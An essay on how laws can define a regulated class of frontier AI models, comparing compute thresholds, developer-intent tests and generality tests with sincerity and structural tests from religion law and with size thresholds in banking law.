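# Defining a regulated class of frontier AI by sincerity, structural and threshold tests

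## What a legal definition does and how it goes wrong

Several governments have written, or tried to write, laws that put extra duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose AI models. A developer may have to tell the government about a model before training it, test the model for dangerous abilities, or protect it against theft. Such models are usually called "frontier models", but the laws use their own terms. The European Union's AI Act regulates "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in 2023 and the US government has since rescinded, applied to "dual-use foundation models". The two terms cover different sets of models, but each singles out a small group for extra duties, so the law has to define which models belong to that group.

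*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, describes what happens when a law leaves the term undefined. "Frontier" has no settled meaning, so a developer cannot tell whether the law applies to its model. It may comply unnecessarily, spending money on tests and paperwork that protect no one, or it may break the law unknowingly and pay a penalty. The uncertainty also lowers compliance, raises enforcement costs, brings more disputes about scope to court, and leaves the public less protected from the risk that prompted the law.

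### Looking at the content, or not

A drafter can choose between two broad kinds of test, substantive and content-neutral. A substantive criterion depends on the content of a thing, such as what a religious belief says or which harmful task a model can perform. A content-neutral criterion lets an official decide who or what belongs to the class without judging its truth, worth or subject matter. Sincerity, structural and threshold tests are all content-neutral. Sincerity tests depend on whether a person honestly holds the belief or purpose claimed, structural tests on how a thing is built, organised or used, and threshold tests on whether a measured quantity exceeds a stated number. In American free speech law, "content-neutral" has a narrower meaning and describes restrictions on speech that apply whatever the message. Here it covers any such test for membership in a legal category, whether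 or not the test concerns speech.

Executive Order 14110 had both kinds side by side. Its main definition turned on high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, with help in making chemical or biological weapons among the examples. To apply that, an official must decide which abilities are dangerous and how good is too good. Until the Department of Commerce produced a more detailed definition, a placeholder applied to the reporting duties: any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. To apply that, an official needs a count. (The placeholder also had a lower number, 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, and that part does look at subject matter. Real definitions are rarely pure.)

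### Over-inclusion and under-inclusion

A definition is over-inclusive when it covers cases its purpose gives no reason to cover, and under-inclusive when it misses cases its purpose gives reason to cover. The classic legal treatment is a 1949 article by Joseph Tussman and Jacobus tenBroek, *The Equal Protection of the Laws*. According to *Generalizing Disability*, a piece in the Michigan Law Review, they began from the paradox that the US Constitution promises equal laws, yet laws constantly sort people into classes and so treat them unequally. They considered over-inclusion the more serious wrong because it burdens innocent bystanders.

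That ranking may not carry over well to AI. Tussman and tenBroek were writing about equal protection, where the innocent bystander is a person who bears a burden for belonging to the wrong group. A company that files an unnecessary report is at most a mild case of this, and a dangerous model that the law fails to cover may also harm innocent people.

Both errors turn up regularly in technology law. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, also from the Institute for Law & AI, describes the first American statute on driverless cars, which Nevada passed in 2011. The statute defined an autonomous vehicle as one that uses artificial intelligence, sensors and satellite positioning to drive itself without a human operator's active intervention. Commentators soon noticed that this covered ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance, and Nevada had to repeal the statute and write another.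 Congress made the opposite mistake in the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992. It wanted royalties on equipment that makes digital copies of music, and it expected people to make those copies on digital tape recorders. Its definition of a digital musical recording left out anything on a computer's hard drive. When the record industry sued the maker of the Rio, an early mp3 player, the court held that the Act did not cover a device that copied only from hard drives. Any manufacturer could then avoid the Act by routing the music through a computer.

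In each case the legislators cared about one feature and wrote a different one, called a proxy, into the law. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* uses the stock example, legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart's rule "no vehicles in the park", to show that the errors depend on the rule's purpose as much as on its words. If the park authority wants to spare visitors diesel fumes, the rule is over-inclusive because it also bans the many vehicles that do not run on diesel. If the authority wants to stop loud music, the rule is under-inclusive because people can carry speakers in by hand.

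Frederick Schauer's 1991 work on rules explains the use of proxies with the example of a "Speed Limit 55" sign. The sign's purpose is safe driving, but it forbids some people from driving safely at 60 and allows others to drive dangerously at 50. Legislators accept both errors because drivers and police can apply the number, whereas they would argue endlessly over "drive safely". An imperfect proxy will normally produce both kinds of error, and a drafter can usually eliminate one only by increasing the other.

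"Drive safely" is what lawyers call a standard, as opposed to a rule, because it states an aim and leaves somebody to work out afterwards what that aim required. US antitrust law grew from a standard in section 1 of the Sherman Act, which simply makes combinations in restraint of trade illegal. *can we rely on law*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says that standards move authority from the lawmaker to the judge and discourage people from inventing clever edge cases, but give a company acting in good faith little advance guidance. Colin Diver argued in 1983 that a good rule is clear, easy to apply and well fitted to its purpose, but that more of one quality tends to mean less of another. Louis Kaplow argued in 1992 that rules cost more to write and standards cost more to apply, so a rule is cheaper overall when the same question comes up often.

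A standard looks fairly good for frontier AI on Kaplow's argument alone, because few models come near a plausible line. But a developer wants to know whether the law covers it before it pays for a training run, and a judge's view some years later would come too late.

### Counting the errors

Moving a legal threshold can reduce one kind of error while increasing another. Suppose 10 of 100 models are dangerous, and a legislature sets a threshold that covers 20 models, 8 of them dangerous. It wrongly covers 12 harmless models and misses 2 dangerous ones. Raising the threshold so that it covers only 8 models, 5 of them dangerous, cuts the number of harmless models covered to 3 but increases the number of dangerous ones missed to 5. Lowering it to cover 40 models, including all 10 dangerous ones, leaves none missed but covers 30 harmless models.

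| Line | Models caught | Dangerous models caught | Wrongly caught | Wrongly missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 8 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Original | 20 | 8 | 12 | 2 |
| Lower | 40 | 10 | 30 | 0 |

The original line makes 14 errors, the higher line 8 and the lower line 30. These counts alone are not enough to choose a line, because a miss and a wrongful catch are not equally harmful. Suppose each wrongful catch does 1 unit of harm and each miss does *k* units. The total harm is then 3 + 5*k* for the higher line, 12 + 2*k* for the original and 30 for the lower. The higher line does the least harm if a miss is less than 3 times as bad as a wrongful catch, and the original does the least if it is between 3 and 9 times as bad. Above 9, the legislature should choose the lower line despite its 30 wrongful catches.

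The size of *k* depends on the duty that comes with membership of the class, so a line that is right for a reporting duty can be badly wrong for a licence, even when the models are the same. If the duty is to file a report, which costs the developer of a harmless model $50,000, and leaving a dangerous model unreported costs society $1 million on average, then *k* is 20. The lower line costs $1.5 million in total, the original $2.6 million and the higher line $5.15 million. If the duty is instead to obtain a licence, which delays a harmless model for months at a cost of $20 million, and a dangerous model that escapes licensing costs $40 million on average, then *k* is 2 and the order reverses. The higher line now costs $260 million, the original $320 million and the lower line $600 million.

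However, a licence should also prevent more harm than a report does, so a miss costs more when the duty is a licence. If that cost is $400 million, *k* is back at 20 and the lower line is best again. The usual claim that over-inclusion is more acceptable under a reporting duty therefore depends on the premise that, as duties get heavier, the burden on harmless models grows faster than the protection. I expect this is often true, but anyone making the claim has to argue it for the duty in question.

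The duty also limits which tests a drafter can use. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) calls for duties in proportion to risk and for thresholds that match the purpose of the law. It also notes that a developer can estimate the computation for a training run before the run begins, but can measure what the model does only after training, and the model's effect on the public only after release. A duty that applies before training therefore cannot depend on either measurement.

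### From compute to capability to risk

An AI model is a very long list of numbers, which training adjusts repeatedly to improve the model's outputs. Each adjustment takes many additions and multiplications. Training compute is the total number of these operations over the whole run, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations), and developers can estimate it in advance with a short formula. FLOP here measures an amount, not a speed. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would need more than 3,000 years to reach 10²⁶ operations, while 30,000 such chips running at full speed would need about 39 days.

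These laws use compute as a proxy for capability, meaning what a model can do, and capability as a proxy for risk. Models have tended to get more capable as developers used more compute on them. Capability is linked to risk because many abilities can serve both good and bad ends. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) points out that a model that helps scientists develop medicines might also help terrorists develop toxins. But the paper also lists factors that capability leaves out, such as how many malicious people would use the model, how skilled and willing they are, and how well society has prepared.

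Errors enter at both links, from compute to capability and from capability to danger. In the 100-model example, suppose that 15 of the 20 models above the original line are highly capable. The other 5 are wrongful catches from the first link, since their developers used a lot of compute and got mediocre models. Another 7 are capable but not dangerous, perhaps because only a few vetted people can use them, which brings the wrongful catches to 12. Of the 2 missed models, one might be a strong model trained with little compute and better methods. The other might be a narrow biology model that isn't highly capable in general. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* identifies this gap in definitions that require high general capability.

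Regulating risk directly would be neater than using proxies, and some industries do it. American aviation guidance says that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Koessler and colleagues regard a limit on risk as the ideal test for AI too, but they judge present estimates of AI risk too unreliable to base the decision on. (For the same reason, nobody can supply the true *k* for the example above.) They advise regulators to decide what level of risk is acceptable, use that to help choose capability thresholds, and rely mainly on those thresholds to decide whether a developer may go ahead. They would use compute as a first filter, to pick out models for closer scrutiny and some precautions. Bommasani and colleagues likewise conclude that compute works best as an easily applied initial screen, if legislators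 use it at all. The two works are not wholly independent, since Anderljung, one of Koessler's co-authors, reviewed a draft of Bommasani and colleagues' California report.

The 100-model example shows the appeal of a filter. The lower line catches every dangerous model and 30 harmless ones. If being caught initially triggers only a report and a closer review, the burden on the 30 harmless models is small, and the regulator can reserve the heavy duties for models that fail the review.

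### What happens once the proxy is law

A proxy that fits well when a law passes can fit badly later. One reason is Goodhart's law, which in its usual wording holds that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Before a compute threshold exists, developers choose how much compute to use without regard to the law, and the amount is some indication of the model's capability. Once a duty starts at 10²⁶ FLOP, a developer planning a run slightly above that has a reason to stop slightly below and increase capability in other ways. It might use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another to gain much of its ability at lower cost. Models just under the threshold then become more capable than their compute suggests.

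States do this as well as companies. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 barred its parties from placing nuclear weapons in orbit around the Earth. The Soviet Union then developed a system that put missiles on an orbital path but brought them down before they completed a circuit, so they were never "in orbit" and the treaty did not forbid them. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* dates a better-worded ban to 1979.

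It is unclear how much gaming to expect with a compute threshold. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* reports a common view that compute is harder to manipulate than the alternatives and tracks performance more closely than a model's size or the amount of its training data. A developer far above the threshold also cannot get below it without giving up a good deal of capability, so gaming should occur mostly near the threshold. Officials can also lose sight of the law's purpose if they come to treat enforcing the number as the goal.

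A fixed compute threshold also becomes a worse test over time, even if nobody games it. Computing gets cheaper, and algorithmic efficiency, the capability a given amount of compute produces, rises. Between 2017 and 2021, the cost of training a basic image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of pictures, fell from $1,000 to $5. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* concludes that a compute threshold will soon be both over-inclusive, as more developers can afford to cross it, and under-inclusive, as capable models appear below it.

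The under-inclusion half of that argument is hard to dispute, but the over-inclusion half depends on the law's purpose. If the purpose is to catch models with dangerous abilities, a 10²⁶ model does not become harmless by becoming cheaper, and the law catches it wrongly only if society has since learned to cope with what it can do. But the 10²⁶ threshold had a second justification. When the executive order and a Californian bill adopted it, the most capable models had used about half as much compute or less, so a model above the threshold would have been unfamiliar. If the purpose is to monitor unfamiliar models, the threshold becomes over-inclusive as soon as models of that size are familiar. Unless the drafter says which purpose the threshold serves, the regulator cannot tell whether it needs to change.

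## Sincerity and structural tests in existing law

Courts have the most experience with this in religion cases. The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government to establish a religion or prohibit its free exercise, and American judges have concluded that no official may rule on whether a doctrine is true. Officials must still decide which bodies are exempt from tax, who is excused from military service and which prisoners may keep their beards. Both of the drafter's errors are possible here too. Kerstiens (2024) warns in *A Historical, Philosophical, and Etymological Study of the Word “Religion”* that if the definition of religion is too broad, there may be so many exemptions that the law has little effect, and if it is too narrow, small and unfamiliar faiths lose their protection.

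Judges have mostly tried to avoid judging the content of a belief by checking whether the believer is sincere or whether the group looks and operates like a religion.

### Honest belief

The leading American case on sincerity is *United States v. Ballard*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1944. Federal prosecutors charged Edna Ballard and her son Donald, of the "I AM" movement, with using the mails to defraud. The movement's leaders had claimed that they could cure illness and had taken a great deal of money from followers. The trial judge told the jury to ignore whether the Ballards' teachings were true and to decide only whether they honestly believed them. The jury convicted, but an appeals court ordered a new trial because it thought prosecutors also had to prove the teachings false.

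The Supreme Court reversed that decision. Justice Douglas wrote for the majority that if a jury could try the Ballards' doctrines, it could try those of any sect. Chapman (2017), in *Adjudicating Religious Sincerity*, reads the outcome as strongly implying that a jury may try sincerity, though Douglas did not say so outright. American courts now routinely require people who claim a religious exemption to show that they are sincere.

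Four justices dissented, for opposite reasons. Chief Justice Stone and two colleagues would have let prosecutors prove that a defendant had never healed anyone, or had never been to San Francisco, where he claimed to have met Saint Germain. Justice Jackson would have dismissed the whole case. He thought the Ballards' teachings were humbug and would gladly have convicted them if doing so set no precedent. But he doubted that a jury could try sincerity apart from truth, because people usually judge whether a speaker believes something by considering whether anyone could. Jurors would have to either ignore their best evidence of sincerity or judge the doctrine itself. Jackson also thought that jurors without religious experience would be poor judges of other people's, and that because believers have doubts, it is hard to say how much doubt turns preaching into fraud.

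Chapman says most legal scholars side with Jackson, but he disagrees with them. He argues that sincerity is separate from truth, using the example of a colour-blind man. If the man calls a green car blue because he believes it is blue, he is sincere but wrong. If he believes a blue car is green and calls it blue to tease his niece, he is insincere but right. The law routinely separates sincerity from truth, for instance when it punishes fraud more heavily than a careless misstatement. Chapman would let courts treat sincerity like any other state of mind, except that nobody could infer that a person is lying from the strangeness of the belief. If there is a jury, the judge would instruct it accordingly.

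The example of the colour-blind man shows that sincerity and accuracy are different. Jackson could have granted this, because his objection was about proof. An instruction doesn't stop a juror from finding a strange belief hard to credit, and Chapman knows of no empirical studies of how juries decide sincerity. Whether Chapman's answer works therefore depends on how much other evidence a court can expect to have.

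### Evidence of sincerity

A person who seeks a religious exemption in the United States normally has to show that they are more likely than not sincere. Courts look first for a motive to lie, meaning a benefit that would appeal to someone without the belief, with money and escape from military service the classic examples. Legislators can weaken the motive in advance, as American draft law did by requiring many objectors to perform other service instead. Some claimants have little motive to lie. The owners of Hobby Lobby, a chain of shops, stood to gain no money by refusing to pay for insurance that covered certain contraceptives.

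Chapman considers a person's own history the most powerful evidence. In *Witmer v. United States* (1955), a young man facing the draft first asked for a farmer's exemption and promised to raise production for the war effort, while also claiming to be a conscientious objector. When his local board refused, he claimed to be a minister, and he told the appeal board that people who supply a war are as responsible as those who fight it. The board noticed that he had recently offered to help supply one, and the Supreme Court upheld its refusal. In 2008 a man charged with importing leopard skins without a permit said that he needed them for a Yoruba initiation ceremony. A friend reported that the man sold African goods to followers of Santeria, a related faith that he despised, and held only Catholic services at home.

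Both men may have been telling the truth, since people convert, lapse and fail to live up to what they believe. Chapman calls Witmer's case a close one. Chapman also suggests comparing the claim with the beliefs of the claimant's community, but admits that this is more controversial. A court that relied on this comparison alone would penalise anyone who disagreed with their congregation.

Canada's Supreme Court, by contrast, has said that courts should not hold a person's different past beliefs or practices against them. *Syndicat Northcrest v. Amselem* arose after Moïse Amselem built a succah, a temporary hut for the nine-day Jewish festival of Succot, on the balcony of his Montreal flat in 1996. The building's rules forbade constructions on balconies, and the owners' association later offered a shared hut in the garden, which he and his Orthodox neighbours refused. The trial judge heard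 two rabbis, preferred the one who testified that Jews had no duty to build their own succahs, and ruled for the association. The Supreme Court reversed him in 2004 by five votes to four, as Chan recounts in *The Duelling Narratives of Religious Freedom*. The majority refused to arbitrate between rabbis and said a court should check only that a belief is in good faith, "neither fictitious nor capricious". Bhabha, in *From Saumur to L. (S.)*, calls this a non-evaluative test.

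Three of the dissenters wanted to require an objective link between the practice and a precept in a text or other article of faith. This requirement would have excluded invented obligations, but it would also have made the court choose between rabbis' opinions again. The fourth dissenter relied on the contract the residents had signed.

The majority's test therefore excludes much of what Chapman thinks most useful. It protects converts but leaves a court with little evidence against a well-prepared liar. A lax sincerity test is acceptable where wrongly granting a claim does little harm. A false claim to a hut on a balcony gives the neighbours an untidy view for nine days, while a false claim to exemption from the draft sends someone else to war.

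The sincerity test also fails when people don't know it exists. In 2015 the comedian John Oliver registered a mock church, "Our Lady of Perpetual Exemption", to ridicule television preachers, and collected tens of thousands of dollars. He said this was entirely legal. Chapman thinks it was not, because Oliver did not believe what the church professed, and worries that if the public shares Oliver's view of the law, it will stop supporting exemptions for anyone. The tax authority can question a church's sincerity, but someone has to bring the case.

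A casebook note published by Oxford University Press suggests that Jackson's objection is weakest when someone seeks an exemption from a general law. The Ballards' followers could decide for themselves whether to pay, but there would be no such check if the state had to presume the good faith of everyone who sought an exemption. A regulator that asks a company what it is building is in much the same position as the state in those cases.

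### When sincerity takes in too much

Sincerity alone can't define religion, because people also hold political opinions sincerely. The American draft statute of the 1960s exempted those who opposed all war because of "religious training and belief". It defined this as belief in relation to a "Supreme Being", and it excluded political, sociological and philosophical views and merely personal moral codes. Daniel Seeger preferred to leave open whether a Supreme Being existed. He professed a religious faith in "a purely ethical creed" and cited Plato, Aristotle and Spinoza. Nobody doubted his sincerity, but the authorities refused him the exemption and a court convicted him of refusing to join the army.

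In *United States v. Seeger* (1965), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for Seeger. It held that a belief qualified if it was sincere and held a place in the person's life "parallel to that filled by the God" of someone who plainly qualified. The justices called this test objective, and in a sense it is, since an official examines the belief's role in the holder's life rather than its content. The Court extended the test in *Welsh v. United States* (1970). Elliott Welsh had rejected belief in a Supreme Being on his application, and the lower courts had distinguished his case from Seeger's for that reason. The Supreme Court reversed them. A textbook chapter, *What is “Religion”?*, summarises the ruling as finding that a man's own description of his beliefs was not a reliable guide, and that Welsh's objections were close enough to Seeger's.

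Oddly for a sincerity test, the Court classified Welsh's belief as religious even though he honestly said it wasn't religious in the ordinary sense. After that, the statute's exclusion of personal moral codes applied to almost nothing. The same chapter concludes that nearly everyone who claims a religious belief now passes this first stage, apart from a few criminal defendants. One couple, for example, said they worshipped marijuana as a deity, and the courts did not believe them.

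The Court limited the conscientious-objector exemption in *Gillette v. United States* (1971), refusing it to a man who objected to the Vietnam War but not to every war. The statute required opposition to "war in any form", so an objection to one particular war did not qualify, however sincere.

### Judging religion from its outward form

Another way to avoid ruling on doctrine is to compare an unfamiliar group with familiar ones. Judge Arlin Adams tried this in *Malnak v. Yogi* (1979), in which a US appeals court had to decide whether a course on Transcendental Meditation in a public school was a religious activity. In a separate opinion, he listed three "indicia", which he offered as typical features of recognised religions and not as a final test. Such religions address ultimate questions such as the meaning of life and death, offer a comprehensive set of answers, and have outward signs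 such as services, clergy, an organisation and attempts to spread.

Only the outward signs in Adams's list are structural. A judge has to examine the content of a belief to find that it deals with ultimate questions. In a 1983 case about payroll tax on a Scientology church, two judges of the High Court of Australia found fault with all three of Adams's criteria. They thought "ultimate questions" would take in philosophies that deny anything supernatural, because it classifies a view by the question addressed and not by the answer. They also noted that a religion need not answer every fundamental question, and that rituals may have nothing to do with religion. Their own test was belief in a supernatural being, thing or principle, together with rules of conduct that give effect to that belief. This test is simpler than Adams's list and openly depends on the content of the belief.

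The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) relies more on form. The tax code gives churches special treatment but does not define the term. The IRS still uses fourteen characteristics that its head set out in 1978, none of which is decisive on its own. They include a distinct legal existence, a recognised creed and form of worship, a formal code of doctrine and discipline, ordained ministers who have completed a course of study, a literature of its own, established places of worship, regular congregations and services, and Sunday schools for the young.

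An official can check most of these criteria without examining doctrine, yet the list plainly describes an established Christian denomination. A new faith has no distinct religious history, and some faiths have no clergy to ordain. The word "recognised" also brings in judgments about content, because someone must decide what counts as recognised. Courts have given particular weight to whether a group has a congregation. In 2010 a federal appeals court held that the Foundation of Human Understanding, which reached its followers mainly through broadcasts and the internet, was not a church for the years in dispute, although nobody disputed that it was religious. A determined fraud, however, could meet some of the criteria by hiring a hall and printing a hymn book.

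### Scientology in the English courts

English law tried a test based on form and had to replace it. Under an Act of 1855, the Registrar General records each "place of meeting for religious worship", and couples can marry in a registered building with a religious ceremony. In *Segerdal* (1970), the Court of Appeal refused registration to a Scientology chapel. Lord Denning held that religious worship meant reverence for God or a deity, and he found that Scientology involved only instruction in a philosophy. Lord Justice Buckley said worship had to include at least some of submission, veneration, praise, thanksgiving, prayer or intercession. His test appeared to concern what people do in a building, but in practice it depended on what they believed about whatever they were addressing.

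Lord Denning saw that Buddhist temples would fail his test, so he called them exceptional cases without explaining why. Officials later extended the exception to Jains and Theosophists. Forty-three years after Lord Denning's judgment, in the UK Supreme Court's *R (on the application of Hodkin and another) v Registrar General* (2013), Lord Toulson took the need for the exception, and the lack of any explanation for it, as strong signs that the general rule was unsound.

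Louisa Hodkin wanted to marry in a Scientology chapel in London, but the Registrar General had refused to register it because of *Segerdal*. The court ruled unanimously in her favour. Lord Toulson described religion as a spiritual or non-secular belief system, held by a group, which claims to explain humanity's place in the universe and teaches its followers how to live accordingly. By "non-secular" he meant that the system goes beyond what the senses can perceive or science can establish, though it need not include a god. He accepted religious services of any kind as worship, and he left it to theologians to settle the finer points of how Scientologists see the infinite.

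Lord Toulson's description, which he said was "not a definitive formula", accommodates minority faiths much better, but it still rests partly on subject matter because a registrar has to decide whether a belief goes beyond science. Law & Religion UK's *Scientology, religion and charity law* (2013) observed that the wording comes close to including humanism. Lord Toulson stopped short of that because English law lets secular couples marry in hotels and similar premises but bans religious services there, so the two groups need separate treatment. Scientologists had been unable to marry in their chapel or to use their own service anywhere else.

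The court kept one part of *Segerdal*, the 1970 case in which the Scientologists had argued that the Registrar General must record any place whose users certified it as a place of worship. The Court of Appeal had rejected this argument because registration brings other advantages, and Parliament was unlikely to have meant people to obtain them on their own word. Lord Wilson and his colleagues agreed, and they accepted self-classification as a start, provided that an official could check it.

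Kerstiens concludes that American courts should stop avoiding the question. He would define religion as claims about the supernatural, claims that follow from them, and actions people take because of them. Judges would need to consider what a claim is about, but not whether it is true. That is probably a fair account of what courts already do. They have mostly kept truth out of the definition, but none has managed to define religion without considering subject matter.

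### Judging the method of an argument

Tax law also has a structural test for opinions. *Big Mama Rag* was a feminist newspaper in Denver whose publisher sought the tax exemption that US law gives to educational bodies. A Treasury regulation allowed an organisation to argue for a point of view and still count as educational if it gave a "full and fair exposition" of the facts, so that readers could form their own opinion. The IRS refused the exemption, partly on the stated ground that the paper promoted lesbianism, and a trial judge upheld the refusal because he found the paper's stance too doctrinaire. In 1980 a federal appeals court struck down the "full and fair" standard as unconstitutionally vague. The court could not tell which facts an article had to include, and it thought that officials would decide according to their own views.

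The IRS responded with the methodology test, which it published in 1986 after using it in litigation. Officials consider how an organisation argues, regardless of its position. Any of four things counts against the organisation: a significant portion of its communications consists of views without supporting facts; it distorts the facts it offers; it makes substantial use of inflammatory and disparaging language and bases its conclusions more on strong feeling than on objective evaluation; or its approach does not help its audience understand the subject because it ignores their background.

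An official can apply some of this test to any cause, for example by checking whether a pamphlet contains any facts. But to find that a writer has distorted a fact, the official must decide what the fact is, and whether a word is "inflammatory" depends a good deal on who is reading. The newspaper's opponents might have found the word "patriarchy" inflammatory. The appeals court that decided *Big Mama Rag* considered the new test in 1983, in a case about a white supremacist group called the National Alliance. It thought the test reduced the vagueness, but did not rule on whether the test removed it, because the group's publications would have failed any reasonable definition of education. The Tax Court upheld the test in 1994. The test at least confines an official's judgement to a few stated points, on which a losing party can challenge it.

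### Intent as a test for AI developers

In AI law, sincerity tests become tests of a developer's intention. Executive Order 14110 imposed reporting duties on companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" potential dual-use foundation models. California's 2025 Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) defines a "frontier developer" as a person who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use" more than a stated amount of compute on it.

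In both laws, the intention test concerns building a model that the law defines by other criteria, and it determines when the developer's duty starts. Without such a test, a law could not require anything of a developer until the training run had passed the compute threshold. This would be a particular problem under SB 53, which defines a frontier model as one that was *trained* with more than that amount of compute. Read literally, that definition excludes a half-finished model, and only the words about intention bring its developer under the law.

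Jackson's objection is much weaker here. An intention to use a given amount of compute leaves evidence in chip orders, data-centre leases, power contracts, budgets and technical plans, most of which involve other companies. A regulator that doubts a developer can also check later whether it did what it planned. The developer's claim resembles the claim about San Francisco, which Stone thought a jury could check, and there is no constitutional reason to leave it unchecked.

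SB 53 covers only those who have begun training, so it excludes a start-up that boasts to investors about a giant model it can't afford. The executive order might have covered that start-up, since nobody had defined "demonstrating an intent". In September 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed to narrow the test by requiring reports from companies that planned a covered training run within the next six months. The government rescinded the order before the department had finalized the rule. The six-month limit is arbitrary, but a company can tell from its schedule whether it would have to report.

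Even a well-drafted intention test will miss some changes of plan. A developer that intends to stop just below the threshold has no covered intention when it begins. If the model turns out well and the developer trains it further, SB 53 covers the developer only through the words "has used", once the extra training has passed the threshold. A developer whose run fails halfway was covered at the start, and it isn't obvious when it stops being covered. Intentions can also differ within a company. The research team may be hoping for a run three times the size of the one the board has approved, so a drafter would do better to refer to approved plans than to intention in general.

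A law that covered only models developers intend for hacking or weapons research would miss models it is meant to reach. Hardly any developer would admit to that intent, and most could truthfully deny it. A model that finds flaws in a company's own software can also find them in someone else's, whatever its developer intended, so even a sincere developer can build a model that the law should cover. Sincerity works as a test for religious exemptions because they exist to protect the believer's conscience, whereas a frontier AI law exists to protect other people, and the developer's honesty does little for them.

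The incentives are also reversed. Oliver had to claim to be a church to get the benefit, whereas an AI developer gets it by denying that its model belongs in the regulated class, which takes no effort. If a legislature wanted to exempt models with a harmless purpose, it could borrow from the draft law and attach a condition that only honest claimants would accept. For example, a company that says its model is for forecasting the weather could agree never to offer it for anything else. An honest company would give up nothing, but the regulator would then be relying mostly on the promise rather than on the model's purpose.

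The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model nevertheless depends partly on what someone is doing with the model. It excludes models that are "used for research, development or prototyping activities" before they go on the market. This spares laboratories from paperwork for each experiment, but it also means that two identical models can be classified differently.

### Generality as a structural test

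For AI, the counterpart to a religion's outward signs is how developers build a model and how widely people can use it. In 2021, Stanford researchers coined the term "foundation model" for a model that is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. Legislators have borrowed the idea, with important differences.

| | Executive Order 14110: "dual-use foundation model" | SB 53: "foundation model" | AI Act, Article 3(63): "general-purpose AI model" |
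|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Broad, generally with self-supervision | A broad data set | A large amount, with self-supervision at scale, as one included case |
| Breadth | Applicable across a wide range of contexts | Designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks | Displays significant generality and competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks |
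| Size | At least tens of billions of parameters | None | None in the article; a recital suggests a billion parameters |
| Dangerous ability | High performance at tasks that pose a serious risk | None | None |

A self-supervised model learns by predicting missing or upcoming parts of its data, so nobody has to label the examples by hand. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts.

SB 53's wording is the closest of the three to a pure structural test, but it still refers to the developer's intention because a model must be "designed for generality of output". If a developer tries to build a coding model and finds that it also writes passable legal advice, someone could argue that the law doesn't cover the model, even though it was trained on broad data and is adaptable. The AI Act avoids this problem by basing its test on what the model displays, but an official then has to judge what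 the model can do, how competently, and over how many tasks. There is no agreed way to count tasks. For example, translation from French and translation from German might be two tasks, one task, or part of a single task called "language".

In its July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI models, the European Commission used a proxy because it thought listing the tasks a model must perform was impractical. As a starting point, a model counts as general-purpose if its developer used more than 10²³ FLOP to train it and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The Commission also gave examples of models that exceed the compute figure but are not general-purpose, including one that only transcribes speech and others that play chess or video games, or model the weather. The speech model meets both parts of the proxy, since it produces text, but the Commission excludes it because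 transcription is all it does well.

These exceptions are easier to justify than Lord Denning's exception for Buddhism. He could not say why Buddhist temples belonged inside a rule about worshipping God, but the Commission can explain that the speech model belongs outside because the proxy stands in for generality, which the model lacks. However, this explanation shows that "significant generality" remains the real test, and that an official must still look at what a model does to apply it. Judging content is a constitutional problem in religion, whereas judging a model's range of tasks is mainly a nuisance that leaves the developer less certain and takes up the regulator's time.

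Developers could also try to make a general model look narrow, as a fraud might try to pass as a church. A company could put a general model behind a website that answers only questions about gardening and call it a gardening model. The AI Act's test applies regardless of how the developer markets the model, and SB 53 similarly refers to what people could adapt the model to do. The executive order included models even if developers supplied them with safeguards against dangerous use. All three apply their tests to the underlying model rather than to the product built on it. Making the model itself narrow is harder, because breadth is much of what customers are paying for.

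The structural conditions exclude many models that a count of operations would catch needlessly. But they can't identify frontier models, because they test whether a model is broad, and frontier models differ from other broad models only in degree. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on text from about eight million web pages. OpenAI presented it as a model that could attempt translation, summaries and answers to questions without special training for each. It would arguably qualify as a foundation model under SB 53, and it passes the billion-parameter mark in the AI Act's recital, yet it struggled to keep a story consistent for a page. Thousands of later models, many small enough to run on a laptop, have the same outward features as the most advanced ones.

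The same conditions exclude narrow biology models, which the executive order covered with a separate compute threshold. SB 53 and the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models have no equivalent. Changing the required breadth doesn't solve this, because a definition loose enough to include a model trained only on genetic sequences would also include the weather model.

Each law therefore adds a criterion that is a matter of degree. The executive order used parameter count and dangerous abilities, with a placeholder compute threshold for reporting. SB 53 classifies a foundation model as a "frontier model" by compute alone, and the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" above a different compute threshold.

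## Numerical thresholds in banking, platform and export law

Legislators used numerical thresholds to define regulated classes long before anyone proposed a compute threshold. Some of these thresholds have been in force long enough that banks have failed while just below the banking thresholds and desktop computers have exceeded the export thresholds.

### Bank assets

After the 2008 financial crisis, the US Congress wanted stricter supervision of banks whose failure could damage the whole economy. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 identified these banks by size instead of having officials pick them one at a time. Section 165 applied to every bank holding company (a company that owns a bank) with total assets of $50 billion or more. These companies had to hold more assets that they could sell quickly, undergo regular stress tests (estimates of their losses in an imagined recession), and write a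 plan for their own orderly failure.

The same threshold covered JPMorgan Chase, which had more than $2 trillion in assets, and regional banks with about $50 billion. The regional banks said that they mostly took deposits and made ordinary loans, and that the economy could survive their failure. Congress accepted much of this argument in May 2018 and raised the threshold to $250 billion, but it allowed the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, to keep applying the stricter rules to banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion. In 2019 the Fed applied milder versions of those rules to most of these banks.

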